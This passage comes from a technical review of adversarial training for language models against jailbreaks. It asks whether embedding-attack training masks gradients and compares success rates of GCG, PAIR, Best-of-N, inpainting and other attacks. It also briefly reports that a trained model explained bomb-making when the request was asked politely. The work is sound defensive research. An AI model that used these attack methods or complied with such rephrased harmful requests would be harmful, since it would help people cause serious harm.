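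R2D2's attack isn't strong, even though it takes a lot of computation. The 2,570 passes cover only five steps of GCG, because each step tests 512 candidate texts. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ran GCG for 500 steps when they tested their own models.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that their method needed nine times as many passes as the same refusal training without an attack, compared with 6,558 times for R2D2. It used about 36 times fewer GPU hours than R2D2, a smaller reduction than in passes. Attacking only the embeddings also took nine times as many passes as plain refusal training. Attacking the hidden layers too added almost no computation, because one backward pass gives the gradient at every layer.

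We can roughly estimate the number of attack steps from the ninefold figure, assuming that each batch held as many harmless examples as harmful ones and that the runs had the same number of updates. Refusal training then takes three forward-and-backward passes per pair of examples, two for the replies to the harmful prompt and one for the harmless conversation. Nine times that is 27 passes, which leaves 24 for the attack. That would be 24 steps, or 12 if each step ran the two replies separately. With more harmless examples per batch, the estimate rises but stays in the tens.

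### How far ten steps can go

Simple arithmetic shows whether CAT's attack can reach the edge of its perturbation set. Each sign step changes every coordinate of a token's vector by the step size α. For Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and Llama 2 7B, α is 0.0001 and each vector has 4,096 coordinates. If every coordinate keeps moving in the same direction, the vector moves by

$$T\alpha\sqrt{k}=10\times 0.0001\times\sqrt{4096}=0.064$$

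where T is the number of steps and k the number of coordinates. This is the maximum. If the signs changed at random from one step to the next, the vector would typically move only about 0.020.

Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius as a fraction of m, the average length of the model's token vectors. For Mistral and Llama 2, the fraction is 0.05, and ten steps can reach the radius only if m is 1.28 or less. For Zephyr, the fraction is 0.075, and m must be about 0.85 or less. The table shows how the Mistral attack would change with m.

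| Average vector length m | Radius | One step as a share of the radius | Fewest steps to reach the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 128% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 26% | 4 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 13% | 8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 6% | 16, so never in ten |

If m is 2, the radius has no effect, because the attack covers at most 64% of the distance to the edge. A longer attack might then break the model inside the stated radius. The model's robustness would be false, but gradient masking need not be the cause, because the model was never trained on perturbations in the outer part of the set.

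If m is 0.1, a single step crosses the whole radius. The later steps start from the edge and are just as large, like the large PGD steps under which He and colleagues saw robustness collapse. The risk of masking would therefore be greater for a model with short token vectors. Anyone with a model's weights can calculate m to find out which case applies.

For Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini, the step size was ten times larger, at 0.001. Gemma's vectors have 2,048 coordinates, which gives a reach of about 0.45. For the CAT radius on these two models, the paper's main text gives 0.1 as the fraction of m, but its list of settings gives 0.3. On Gemma, ten steps could reach the edge for any m up to 4.5 if the fraction was 0.1, but only up to 1.5 if it was 0.3.

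An attack's strength depends on the direction of each step as well as the distance it can cover. CAT limits the length of each token's change, and under such a limit the most efficient small step follows the gradient. A sign step moves every coordinate by the same amount, including those that barely affect the loss. If the gradient's entries followed a bell curve, a sign step would achieve about 80% of the gain of a gradient step of the same length. If a few entries were much larger than the rest, it would achieve less.

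Fu and Wang use gradient steps in their own version of CAT. The attack takes ten steps of length 0.01 within a radius of 0.05, so it can travel twice the radius in total. Their formula treats the radius as an absolute length, not a fraction of m. Each step is a fifth of the radius, the same proportion as in the ten-step PGD training that stayed stable in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's image experiments.

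The attack always starts from the unchanged prompt, so for a given state of the model it follows the same path every time, and an obstacle on that path will always stop it. Random starting points would vary the path, as they did in the tests of logit pairing.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained on a wider range of harmful prompts. They set the radius to ten million, mainly to have one fewer setting to tune. A radius that large is effectively infinite, so only the number and size of the steps limit the attack. They used a step size of 0.1, with 20 steps for Llama 3 8B and 40 for Qwen2.5 14B. If these are sign steps, as in the original CAT, 20 of them could move a Llama vector by as much as 128, or 2,000 times the reach of CAT on Mistral. Even if each step had a total length of 0.1, the reach would be 2.

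This attack is much less likely to stop short, but its lack of a radius makes a claim of robustness harder to test. When an attack has a radius, an evaluator can search the same set of permitted changes for longer and see whether the model still resists. Here the number of steps helps define that set, so doubling the steps also enlarges it. Success with 200 steps would therefore not show whether the 20-step attack had missed a successful change within its reach.

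### A theory of the radius

Fu and Wang try to explain why training on changed embeddings should help against text-based attacks. They prove a result for a linear transformer, a simplified model that leaves out most of the non-linear operations of a real language model.

The model's task is also simple. A prompt contains N worked examples, each a list of numbers with a label, and ends with one list whose label is missing. In every prompt, one hidden linear rule produces all the labels, and the model has to infer the rule from the examples. In training, an attacker can change the embedding of each example by up to ε. In the test, an attacker changes the last M examples themselves by up to ρ each, which stands in for adding a harmful suffix to a prompt. The proof bounds the expected error R under the test attack:

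$$R\;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If the singular values stay the same, a larger training radius ε makes the fraction smaller. In this model, resistance to changed embeddings therefore carries over to changed inputs.

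The reason is that ε² appears inside a matrix inverse in the formula for the trained model, much like the penalty in ridge regression. A larger radius therefore shrinks the model's predictions towards zero, which leaves an attacker less to distort. But a model that always predicts zero would be perfectly stable but useless. In the proof, the O(1) term is twice the error of such a model, so the bound never guarantees a lower error than the model would get by ignoring the prompt.

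The effect is also tiny when the radius is small. If we set σ_min to 1 and ignore the constants, a radius of 1 halves the fraction, while a radius of 0.05 lowers it by less than 0.001%. These values come from the simple model and don't transfer directly to a real language model, but they make the theory a weak explanation of results at small radii.

Experiments on real models give the theory limited support. Xhonneux and colleagues state that larger radii made Gemma more robust and less useful, but in their appendix they say the same results show the opposite. Fu and Wang also derived a training method that penalizes the spread of the singular values. On Llama 2 7B, it reduced GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6%. On Vicuna 7B, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 16.4%, while the model's helpfulness score rose from 36.7% to 65.1%.

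Those gains may not come from the penalty. The new method also used a weight of 0.1 for the adversarial loss, compared with 0.5 in the CAT baselines, and a lower weight alone could make a model more helpful. Varying the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1.0 made little consistent difference, which Fu and Wang attribute to the optimiser.

The theory's main limitation for studying weak attacks is that it doesn't model the search for an attack. It defines training by the exact worst change within the radius, and the proof then replaces this with a formula that is always at least as large. As in certified training, a model trained on such a formula can't lower its loss by making an attack fail. Real CAT takes ten gradient steps and trains on the result, so the bound would not apply to a model that had learned to make those steps fail.

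## Do language models trained on few-step embedding attacks mask their gradients?

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether a generative language model trained with a one-step embedding attack masks its gradients. There is more evidence on models trained with CAT's usual ten attack steps, and most of it suggests that masking is not the main reason text attacks fail against them.

Resisting changes to embeddings within the training radius is a different ability from resisting harmful prompts written as text, because a text attack moves the embeddings much further than CAT's inner attack does. If two token vectors both have the average length m and lie at right angles, replacing one with the other moves the embedding by 1.41m, about 28 times the radius of 0.05m that Xhonneux and colleagues used for Mistral 7B. A model could therefore have misleading gradients within the radius and still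 be hard to break with text, or have accurate gradients there and be easy to break with text.

### Results against text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked their models with the first 40 prompts of the HarmBench test set, so each prompt counts for 2.5 percentage points. Besides GCG, they ran three attacks that don't need the target's gradients. AutoDAN improves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, based on the target's replies. The in-context attack puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the request. The table gives attack success rates.

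| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 42% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 85% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
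| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper's own results table labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but its text and list of settings describe it as CAT.)

AutoDAN and the in-context attack also became much less successful after training, which masking alone would not explain. PAIR was the exception, breaking the CAT-trained Mistral on 77.5% of prompts, compared with 17.5% for GCG, and the CAT-trained Phi-3 on 40%, compared with 5%. Because GCG uses gradients and PAIR does not, PAIR's higher success rate is a reason to suspect masking.

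But PAIR rewrites the whole request while GCG adds tokens to the end of it, so PAIR may reach prompts that GCG can't produce. On Phi-3, PAIR's success rate was the same before and after CAT. The gap between the two attacks was also much smaller when Fu and Wang trained a later version of Mistral 7B with CAT, with PAIR succeeding 12.2% of the time and GCG 7.4%.

Some of the apparent robustness may come from models becoming less willing or less able to answer anything. The CAT-trained Phi-3 answered only 65% of 40 harmless commands such as "Tell me a story", down from 97.5% before CAT. CAT also reduced the helpfulness score of Fu and Wang's Mistral from 91.0% to 15.8%. A model that refuses or answers badly will resist attacks whether or not they use gradients, so robustness results need to be read alongside tests of usefulness.

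### The one-step experiment

All the trained models in the table learned from ten-step attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma 2B with a version of CAPO whose inner attack takes one step as large as the radius, keeping the other settings the same. By their count, this reduces each update from 768 forward and 768 backward passes to 192 of each.

GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points, from 70% to 7.5%, against the one-step model, compared with a final rate of 17.5% against the ten-step model. That gap is only three successes against seven, so it is weak evidence that the one-step model is more robust. If the two models were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten. The one-step model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell slightly more, by 2.5 points compared with 1.4 for the ten-step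 model.

This result doesn't show whether the one-step model is robust or only masks its gradients, because the only attack Xhonneux and colleagues ran on it was GCG, which uses gradients to choose candidate tokens. They ran no others because attacks on language models take so much computation, and they call the experiment preliminary.

Training with a full-radius step also resembles the image training that collapsed. If the attack uses the sign of the gradient, as in the ten-step version, each of Gemma's 2,048 coordinates moves by the whole radius. The full vector then moves about 45 times the radius, and the projection brings it back to the edge of the permitted set. The attack always starts from the unchanged prompt and lands on that edge. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* reports that larger one-step sizes make catastrophic overfitting more likely in image models.

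As another control, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3 without the embedding attack, using either the loss that CAPO adapts or NPO, a second preference-training method. GCG's success rate changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, or one prompt. Training on preferred and rejected replies alone therefore doesn't explain CAPO's gains, and the embedding attack must contribute to them.

The attack's contribution could still be masking, because a model can only learn to defeat an attack that is used in its training. Real robustness and masking would therefore both disappear if the attack were removed. A control trained on random changes of the same size would be more informative, since it would show whether the gradient steps help more than noise does. Casper and colleagues ran such a control for latent adversarial training on images, but there is none for CAPO.

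### How much GCG depends on good gradients

GCG should tolerate poor gradients better than PGD does, because it uses them only to shortlist replacement tokens. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, although their aim was to make attacks faster. They fitted a linear model to predict the gradient from one of the language model's hidden layers, then ran GCG for 25 steps using the predictions instead of the real gradients.

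The attack worked about as well with predicted gradients as with exact ones. On HarmBench prompts, its success rate was 50.9% with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact ones for Qwen2.5-3B, 19.4% and 17.2% for Llama 2 7B, and 4.4% and 5.0% for Qwen3-4B. Random suffixes with no search succeeded on only 5.9% of prompts for Qwen2.5 and 8.1% for Llama 2, so the search did raise the success rate on those models. In a related embedding attack on Qwen2.5, the predicted gradient had the right sign for only about 60% of its entries, where guessing would give 50%.

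Mild masking therefore seems unlikely to stop GCG. Severe masking still could, because a gradient that systematically points the wrong way would fill the shortlist with bad candidates. None of these three models had been adversarially trained with embedding attacks, so the result for noisy gradients doesn't show how GCG performs when training has distorted the gradients.

GCG also takes its gradients at the tokens of an added suffix, which CAT's training prompts don't contain. A distortion the model learned around those prompts might not extend to the suffix. For both reasons, GCG's failure against the one-step model is some evidence, though weak, that the model really resists text attacks.

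### Attacks that use no gradients

Gradient-free attacks make a better test. Xhonneux and colleagues ran the simple adaptive attack, which puts the request into a hand-written template and adds a suffix. It improves the suffix by random search, changing some tokens at random and keeping the change if it makes a compliant opening more likely. The attack succeeded against the original Phi-3 on every prompt, but never against the CAT and CAPO versions of Phi-3 or the CAT-trained Zephyr.

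Zero successes out of 40 are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Also, although the attack is called adaptive, Xhonneux and colleagues ran the commands that its designers had published for other models and did not tailor the template to CAT. If a trained model firmly refuses anything in that template, random changes to the suffix may not measurably change the loss, which leaves nothing to guide the search. Random search can also get stuck, as the gradient-free attack did on the image networks that Mosbach and colleagues trained with logit pairing.

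Fu and Wang trained six language models with ten-step CAT and attacked each one with GCG and two suffix attacks that don't use the target's gradients. BEAST builds a suffix token by token with a beam search, which keeps several promising candidates at once. GCQ queries the model with candidate suffixes over 200 rounds. All three attacks could add 20 tokens, so they had roughly the same constraints. Each percentage in the table is an average over five tries on each of 100 prompts, and the arrows go from the original model's result to the trained model's.

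| Model | GCG | BEAST | GCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 81.8% → 14.4% | 75.0% → 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 65.8% → 5.0% | 69.8% → 3.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 18.2% → 17.2% | 5.6% → 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 20.8% → 4.4% | 6.0% → 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 71.6% → 21.2% | 59.8% → 17.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 37.2% → 11.2% | 10.6% → 2.6% |

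After CAT training, neither BEAST nor GCQ clearly outperformed GCG, as both should have if CAT had mainly made gradients misleading. BEAST's largest lead over GCG on a trained model is 1.8 points, well within the noise for 100 prompts, and GCQ never leads. The gradient-free attacks also lost most of their success on five of the six models. This is the best available evidence that ten-step CAT does more than hide harmful prompts from gradient attacks.

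The results for Llama 2 are less clear-cut. GCG's success rate fell by 17.4 points, while BEAST's hardly changed and GCQ's rose slightly. Masking could explain part of this pattern. It may instead be that BEAST and GCQ broke only the easiest prompts even before training, and that CAT mainly protected the harder ones that only GCG could break. GCG remained the most successful of the three after training, so its gradients were still useful.

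All this evidence concerns ten-step training. No published gradient-free result seems to exist for one-step CAPO.

### The unlimited attack

Xhonneux and colleagues ran one test meant to detect masking. They attacked their models' embeddings with no limit on the size of the change, and the loss fell to zero for every model, whether or not it had been adversarially trained. They concluded that obfuscated gradients were not a problem.

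The test does rule out useless gradients, because an attack can't follow the gradient to a harmful answer if the gradient is zero, as it was in networks trained with defensive distillation.

But a network with catastrophic overfitting would pass this test. PGD can still break such a network by following its gradients in several short steps, and only the single long step used in training has stopped working.

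A language model could be in the same state. It might resist the short attack used in its training while a longer attack finds harmful embeddings within the same radius. An attack with no limit on perturbation size couldn't distinguish this model from one that was truly robust within the radius, because it could leave the radius and succeed against both. In tests of other defences, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) found that unrestricted embedding attacks "essentially always succeed".

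The more relevant test kept the attack within the radius used in training. Xhonneux and colleagues report that the trained models were more robust than the originals under this attack. They attacked the originals within a radius of 0.05, no larger than any of the training radii, so the comparison did not favour the trained models.

How much this means depends on the attack's strength, and the written description doesn't give the number of steps or restarts. An attack with the same ten steps as in training would only repeat the search that the models were trained to resist. On Mistral and Llama 2, ten steps of the training size might not reach the edge of the permitted set. A convincing test would need many more steps, several step sizes and random starting points.

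### A correlation from very few models

Xhonneux and colleagues also compared the loss under embedding attacks with the loss under GCG, across several versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. The correlation between the two losses was 0.99 (p = 0.0075). They took this as a sign that robustness to embedding attacks carries over to text.

These two numbers imply a very small sample. With four data points, the standard two-sided p-value for a correlation r is simply

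$$p = 1 - |r|$$

so a p-value of 0.0075 means that r is 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99. With five points, a correlation of 0.99 would give a p-value of about 0.002 or less, and with seven it would be below 0.0001. If they used the standard test, the correlation comes from four versions of one model.

Even a large sample would not rule out masking here. GCG and the embedding attack both rely on gradients, so misleading gradients could make both fail. The Gemma versions in these experiments also varied so much that almost any two measures of attack success would be correlated across them. In a related comparison of seven versions, some were highly robust but useless, while others were less robust than an ordinary model.

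Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tested whether attacks that need little compute can predict how often an ensemble of compute-heavy attacks succeeds. Embedding attacks and direct requests both predicted this well, with a linear correlation of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.94. Direct requests did so even though they rarely produce harmful answers and involve no search. A high correlation may therefore reflect a model's general willingness to comply, so it is poor evidence that the embedding attack finds the worst inputs.

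### One step and ten steps on ordinary language models

The risk of one-step training depends partly on how much a one-step attack misses. Ciosek and colleagues ran embedding attacks with different numbers of steps on HarmBench prompts that the unaltered models refused. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

| Model | One step | Two steps | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 16.5% | 32.4% | 35.6% |
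| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 31.0% | 59.9% | 72.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 18.6% | 39.3% | 41.4% | 49.3% |

One step finds only about a third as many harmful embeddings as ten steps. On Qwen2.5, success was still clearly rising between five and ten steps, so even ten may miss many. The exact ratios may not carry over to CAT, because its settings differ and Ciosek and colleagues chose the radius to suit their faster method. But the gradient evidently changes enough within the radius to make a single step unreliable.

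Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, reached the opposite view for BERT, an older language model that they trained to classify text. They computed one-step and multi-step embedding attacks on 1,000 film reviews and found that the two attacks' changes had the same sign in more than 90% of dimensions. They concluded that the extra steps were redundant.

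They measured this on a model with ordinary fine-tuning and on one trained with PGD, but not on one trained with a one-step attack. In image classifiers, one-step and multi-step attacks also perform similarly at first and diverge only as one-step training continues. Agreement of 90% is also not especially high. When two directions agree in sign in 90% of dimensions, the cosine between their signs is 0.8. In Pan's image networks, the cosine between the training attack and PGD was 0.79 shortly before the networks collapsed.

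### One-step training on BERT

The robustness results from BERT are more informative than the comparison of directions. Yang and colleagues trained with a one-step attack for 30 epochs, starting each attack from a small random change along the direction found in the previous epoch. They then tested the models with four attacks. TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger use only the model's outputs, while GBDA uses its gradients. TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words, and TextBugger also alters individual characters. The table gives accuracy under attack on film reviews (IMDB), news articles (AG News) and pairs of questions and sentences (QNLI).

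| Task | Training | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Ordinary | 24.5% | 20.3% | 48.7% | 0.4% |
| IMDB | One-step | 70.8% | 55.1% | 75.0% | 46.8% |
| AG News | Ordinary | 20.5% | 6.5% | 42.7% | 0.4% |
| AG News | One-step | 62.3% | 48.0% | 63.6% | 26.5% |
| QNLI | Ordinary | 5.3% | 3.5% | 10.9% | 16.3% |
| QNLI | One-step | 48.3% | 33.0% | 44.3% | 42.3% |

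One-step training improved accuracy under every attack, including the three that gradient masking can't affect. After training, the gradient attack was the most damaging of the four on IMDB and AG News, whereas strong masking should have made it one of the weakest. On QNLI it did less damage than BERT-Attack, but that was already true before training. This comparison between attacks is rough because they allow different changes to the text.

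The one-step models also did better than models trained with five-step PGD, which had 26.3% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB. But the PGD figures come from an earlier paper, and those models trained for only 10 epochs to make the total training time about equal, so this doesn't show that one step is better than five. A more careful comparison would also give both methods the same number of epochs.

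Yang and colleagues also saw no sudden collapse when they trained for up to 40 epochs, only a slight decline on IMDB after the thirtieth. Making the training attack five times its normal size reduced accuracy under TextFooler, but even the worst of these models did better than every rival method. The direction of the attack on a given review also stayed fairly stable, with 77% to 97% of signs unchanged from one epoch to the next. In image models, by contrast, Golgooni and colleagues saw the attack change sharply during the epoch of the collapse.

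These results are reassuring about resistance to changed words. They don't establish robustness within the embedding radius, because Yang and colleagues did not test the one-step models against multi-step embedding attacks. The results also may not carry over to chat models. BERT chooses between a few labels, whereas a chat model has to keep refusing throughout a long answer, and its attackers may add new text instead of changing a few words.

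### Reasons to expect masking, and reasons not to

CAT's short attack follows a single path from the unchanged prompt towards one fixed harmful reply, so the model can lower its loss by blocking that path. One-step CAPO makes this even easier, because the path is a single jump to the edge of the allowed perturbation region.

Low-rank fine-tuning may make masking less likely. It freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to each chosen weight matrix, built from two much thinner matrices. This leaves less freedom to reshape the loss. Xhonneux and colleagues trained this way, and so did Fu and Wang.

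However, it is not a strong safeguard. With Fu and Wang's settings, the corrections to Llama 2 7B's attention layers alone contain about 34 million trainable parameters. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced catastrophic overfitting with far fewer, in a network with only four filters.

Training is also short, with 60 updates in Fu and Wang's CAT runs and 360 in the CAPO runs of Xhonneux and colleagues, so a run might end before a collapse like those in image networks could develop. But CAPO goes through its harmful prompts 20 times, and the image network that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli followed collapsed in fewer than 20 epochs. Even if short training does protect these models, longer training may remove that protection.

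The design of the losses may also help. Because of CAT's cut-offs and CAPO's fixed target, making a failed attack fail more completely does little to lower either loss.

The strongest reason to doubt that masking explains the results is that text attacks work far outside the training radius. A loss surface distorted only within 0.05m of the original embeddings can make attacks that follow local gradients fail, but it can't stop BEAST or random search, which compare whole tokens. Those attacks also became less successful, so ten-step CAT must have changed how the models respond to harmful requests more generally, through better recognition of harm, broader refusal or both.

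Later methods may reduce any masking. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* describes one such method, MixAT, which adds text attacks to CAT and takes about as long to run. The training signal then no longer depends on the embedding attack alone. The ensemble adversarial training of Tramèr and colleagues reduced masking in image classifiers in a similar way.

### The measurement that is missing

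*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* compared the loss that one-step and multi-step attacks reach on image classifiers at different stages of training. The same comparison on one-step CAPO would nearly settle the question. An evaluator would attack the trained Gemma within its training radius, once with the one-step attack and once with a long attack from many starting points, and measure how much higher the loss is under the long attack.

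The evaluator would have to repeat this on the original Gemma, because a gap alone would be weak evidence of masking. The long attack already does far better on ordinary language models. Ciosek and colleagues measured 72.1% against 24.5% on a Qwen model that had not been trained to resist embedding attacks. If training caused masking, the gap would widen during training while harmful embeddings remained inside the radius.

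Adding a random start to the attack could provide a second sign of masking. When Ciosek and colleagues attacked three models with HarmBench prompts, a random start changed the one-step attack's success rate by less than two percentage points. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, a random first step more than doubled the error rate of an Inception v3 model with masked gradients. A similar jump in a one-step CAPO model, but not in the original Gemma, would be hard to explain without masking.

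## If gradients are not masked, why do these models still fail?

Even if their gradients are accurate, language models trained with CAT may fail because attackers and users phrase requests in ways that the training prompts did not cover. This difference between training prompts and prompts in use is the distribution gap.

Putting a harmful request in the past tense is sometimes enough to make a chat model answer it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, argue that such requests fall outside the examples that teach models to refuse. Fine-tuning on past-tense requests made correct refusals feasible, so the models could learn to refuse them but had lacked the examples. It is hard to predict which rewordings will get past refusal training. The training carries over well between many languages but can fail on the past tense. Andriushchenko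 and Flammarion suggest this is because models represent a concept similarly in each language but must represent different tenses differently.

### Two errors in one objective

Hu and colleagues explain these failures by separating two errors in adversarial training. The aim is a low worst-case loss over q, the distribution of all the prompts and harmful replies that could occur:

$$R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

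Training falls short of this in two ways. It uses a limited set of prompts D instead of q, and it uses the change that the inner attack finds instead of the worst one. Let R_emp be the true worst-case loss averaged over D, and R_train the loss that the attack actually reaches on D. Then

$$R_{\mathrm{pop}}-R_{\mathrm{train}}=\underbrace{(R_{\mathrm{pop}}-R_{\mathrm{emp}})}_{\text{coverage error}}+\underbrace{(R_{\mathrm{emp}}-R_{\mathrm{train}})}_{\text{search error}}$$

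Uesato and colleagues call the search error obscurity. Both gradient masking and an attack that stops too early increase it. The distribution gap increases the coverage error. A perfect inner attack would remove the search error but would not change the coverage error.

Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods worked on the search error and neglected coverage. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, a text generator that can write prompts to go with a given reply. For each of 100 harmful tasks, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were about to train. They then ran CAT's embedding attack around each of the 1,600 prompts.

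### Results on Llama 3 8B

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger et al., 2025) introduced inpainting, the most revealing test. In this attack, a diffusion language model writes natural-sounding prompts without any access to the model under attack. Best-of-N randomly changes the request, such as by scrambling words or switching capital letters. The table gives the share of 100 harmful tasks on which each attack succeeded at least once.

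| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The 88% for CAT is the share of tasks for which at least one of Inpainting's 1,024 prompts worked. If every prompt had the same independent chance of working, a chance of about 0.2% would produce this figure. But Best-of-N had 1,000 tries per task and never succeeded against CAT, so the number of tries does not explain the difference between the two attacks.

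A short inner attack is also an unlikely explanation, because Hu and colleagues retrained the CAT model with the same far-reaching embedding attack they used for DAT.

Training on the diffusion prompts without the embedding attack (fifth row) reduced inpainting's success to 23%, but Best-of-N still broke the model on 88% of tasks. CAT had the opposite weakness, and only the combination did fairly well against both attacks. Both errors therefore matter, but the two attacks don't measure them separately. Best-of-N also searches outside the usual embedding radius, because scrambling a word changes its tokens.

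DAT made the model more robust than CAT did without making it refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the DAT and CAT models both complied with 46.4%, compared with 66.0% before training. DAT was also more robust on a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, where at least one attack succeeded on 93% of tasks after CAT and 18% after DAT.

### Does wider coverage cause the improvement?

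Hu and colleagues varied the number of diffusion prompts per task. Inpainting succeeded on 54% of tasks with one prompt and on 22% with 16, while compliance with harmless requests stayed about the same.

The kind of training prompt mattered as well as the number. A model trained on the 16 prompts per task most likely to produce the harmful reply resisted inpainting on 78% of tasks, while one trained on the 16 least likely resisted it on 39%. Both models complied equally with harmless requests. Training on a single prompt per task of the likely kind gave 46%, more than training on 16 of the unlikely kind, so extra data alone does not explain the gain.

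These experiments support the coverage explanation, but they use the same kind of generated prompt for training and testing. The tasks were different, so the model had not simply memorised the test. It may still have learned to recognise the generator's style, which would help less against prompts that people write themselves.

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from using generated prompts in place of real ones:

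$$|R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\mathrm{diff}}(\theta)|\le 2M\varepsilon_q$$

R_diff is the worst-case loss averaged over the generator's prompts, and M is a bound on the size of the loss. The last factor, ε_q, is the average total variation distance between the generator's prompts and the real ones for a given harmful reply. It is 0 if the two distributions match and 1 if they do not overlap.

The bound gives little assurance about the trained models. Nobody has measured ε_q for the generator, and at ε_q = 1 the bound allows the two losses to differ by 2M, the largest difference possible between two numbers from −M to M. The proof also assumes that the loss is bounded. Clipping would ensure this, but Hu and colleagues removed CAT's cut-offs because the models became more robust without them. Finally, they trained only on the most effective generated prompts, whereas the theorem applies to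 the generator's full output.

### When a black-box attack beats a white-box one

Inpainting, which uses no gradients, broke the CAT model 22 times as often as GCG, which uses them. This gap doesn't by itself show that CAT masked the gradients, although a similar comparison revealed masking in image classifiers, when transferred attacks did better than attacks using the target's own gradients.

That reasoning works when both attacks search the same perturbation set. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, including ignore the gradient, so a good white-box attack should do at least as well. If it does worse, either its gradients are misleading or its settings are poor. The attacks on language models search different sets:

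$$\begin{aligned}
T_{\text{embedding}}(x)&=\{E(x)+\delta:\ \lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon\}\\
T_{\text{suffix}}(x)&=\{x\oplus s:\ s\in V^m\}\\
T_{\text{rephrasing}}(x)&=\mathcal{R}(x)
\end{aligned}$$

CAT searches the embedding set. GCG searches the suffix set, which contains every prompt made by appending m tokens from the vocabulary V to the request x. The rephrasing set contains every way of rewording the request. Inpainting writes whole new prompts, most of which GCG could not produce even with perfect gradients.

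Lüdke and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B, with the model before adversarial training as a control. Their version of PGD was adapted to produce text.

| Attack | Uses gradients | No adversarial training | Latent adversarial training | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 70% | 20% | 1% |
| PGD | Yes | 13% | 0% | 1% |
| PAIR | No | 25% | 14% | 1% |
| Best-of-N | No | 100% | 6% | 2% |
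| Inpainting | No | 100% | 98% | 88% |

Inpainting already beat GCG on the original model, by 100% to 70%, so its lead after adversarial training does not show that the training masked the gradients. Masking also cannot explain why Best-of-N's success rate fell from 100% to 6% and 2%, because Best-of-N uses no gradients.

More directly, masking can't be hiding these failures because the inpainting prompts enter the model as ordinary text, with no change to their embeddings. In the notation of the objective, the loss is already high at δ = 0 for a prompt x outside D, so an attacker who has this prompt doesn't need a gradient to find a perturbation.

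The model could still have masked gradients around its training prompts, and it might have learned less about harmful requests in general because the inner attack was weak. Inpainting can't rule this out. A fair comparison has to use the same perturbation set for every attack. Fu and Wang's suffix attacks nearly met this condition, and the gradient-free ones did not clearly outperform GCG.

### Refusals that depend on phrasing

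Some gaps in coverage are visible without any attack. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the harmful requests in the usual training sets are mostly commands, beginning with phrases such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". In conversation, their trained models tended to refuse requests phrased this way but accept the same requests phrased differently. The clearest example was a Zephyr model trained with the GCG-based method R2D2. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it also explained how to build a bomb when asked with the same polite wording.

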